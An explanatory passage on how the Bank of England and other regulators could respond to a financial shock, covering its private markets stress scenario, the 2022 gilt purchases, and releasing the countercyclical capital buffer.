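The Bank of England's private markets scenario includes little state support: governments have limited room for large new programmes, and the Bank keeps reducing its bond holdings by £70 billion a year. The Bank's existing emergency lending remains available, but only to eligible institutions. If the firms in the exercise cope, that will be stronger evidence of resilience than if the test had included more state support.

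Central banks can still carry out some kinds of rescue when inflation is high. In autumn 2022 the Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of government bonds to stop a panic among pension funds, while it was raising interest rates to fight inflation. It could do this because the purchases were small and brief, and it sold the bonds within months. A central bank could respond to an AI panic in the same way if sound borrowers needed cash for a few weeks, but not if lenders had suffered permanent losses.

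Regulators can also let banks use capital built up in good times, which costs taxpayers nothing. If the Financial Policy Committee released its 2% requirement, a bank with £100 billion of risk-weighted assets could use £2 billion of this capital. At a capital requirement of 13%, that could support about £15 billion of ordinary company loans, provided the bank hadn't already lost the money. The Federal Reserve has the same tool but has kept its requirement at zero, so it has nothing to release.
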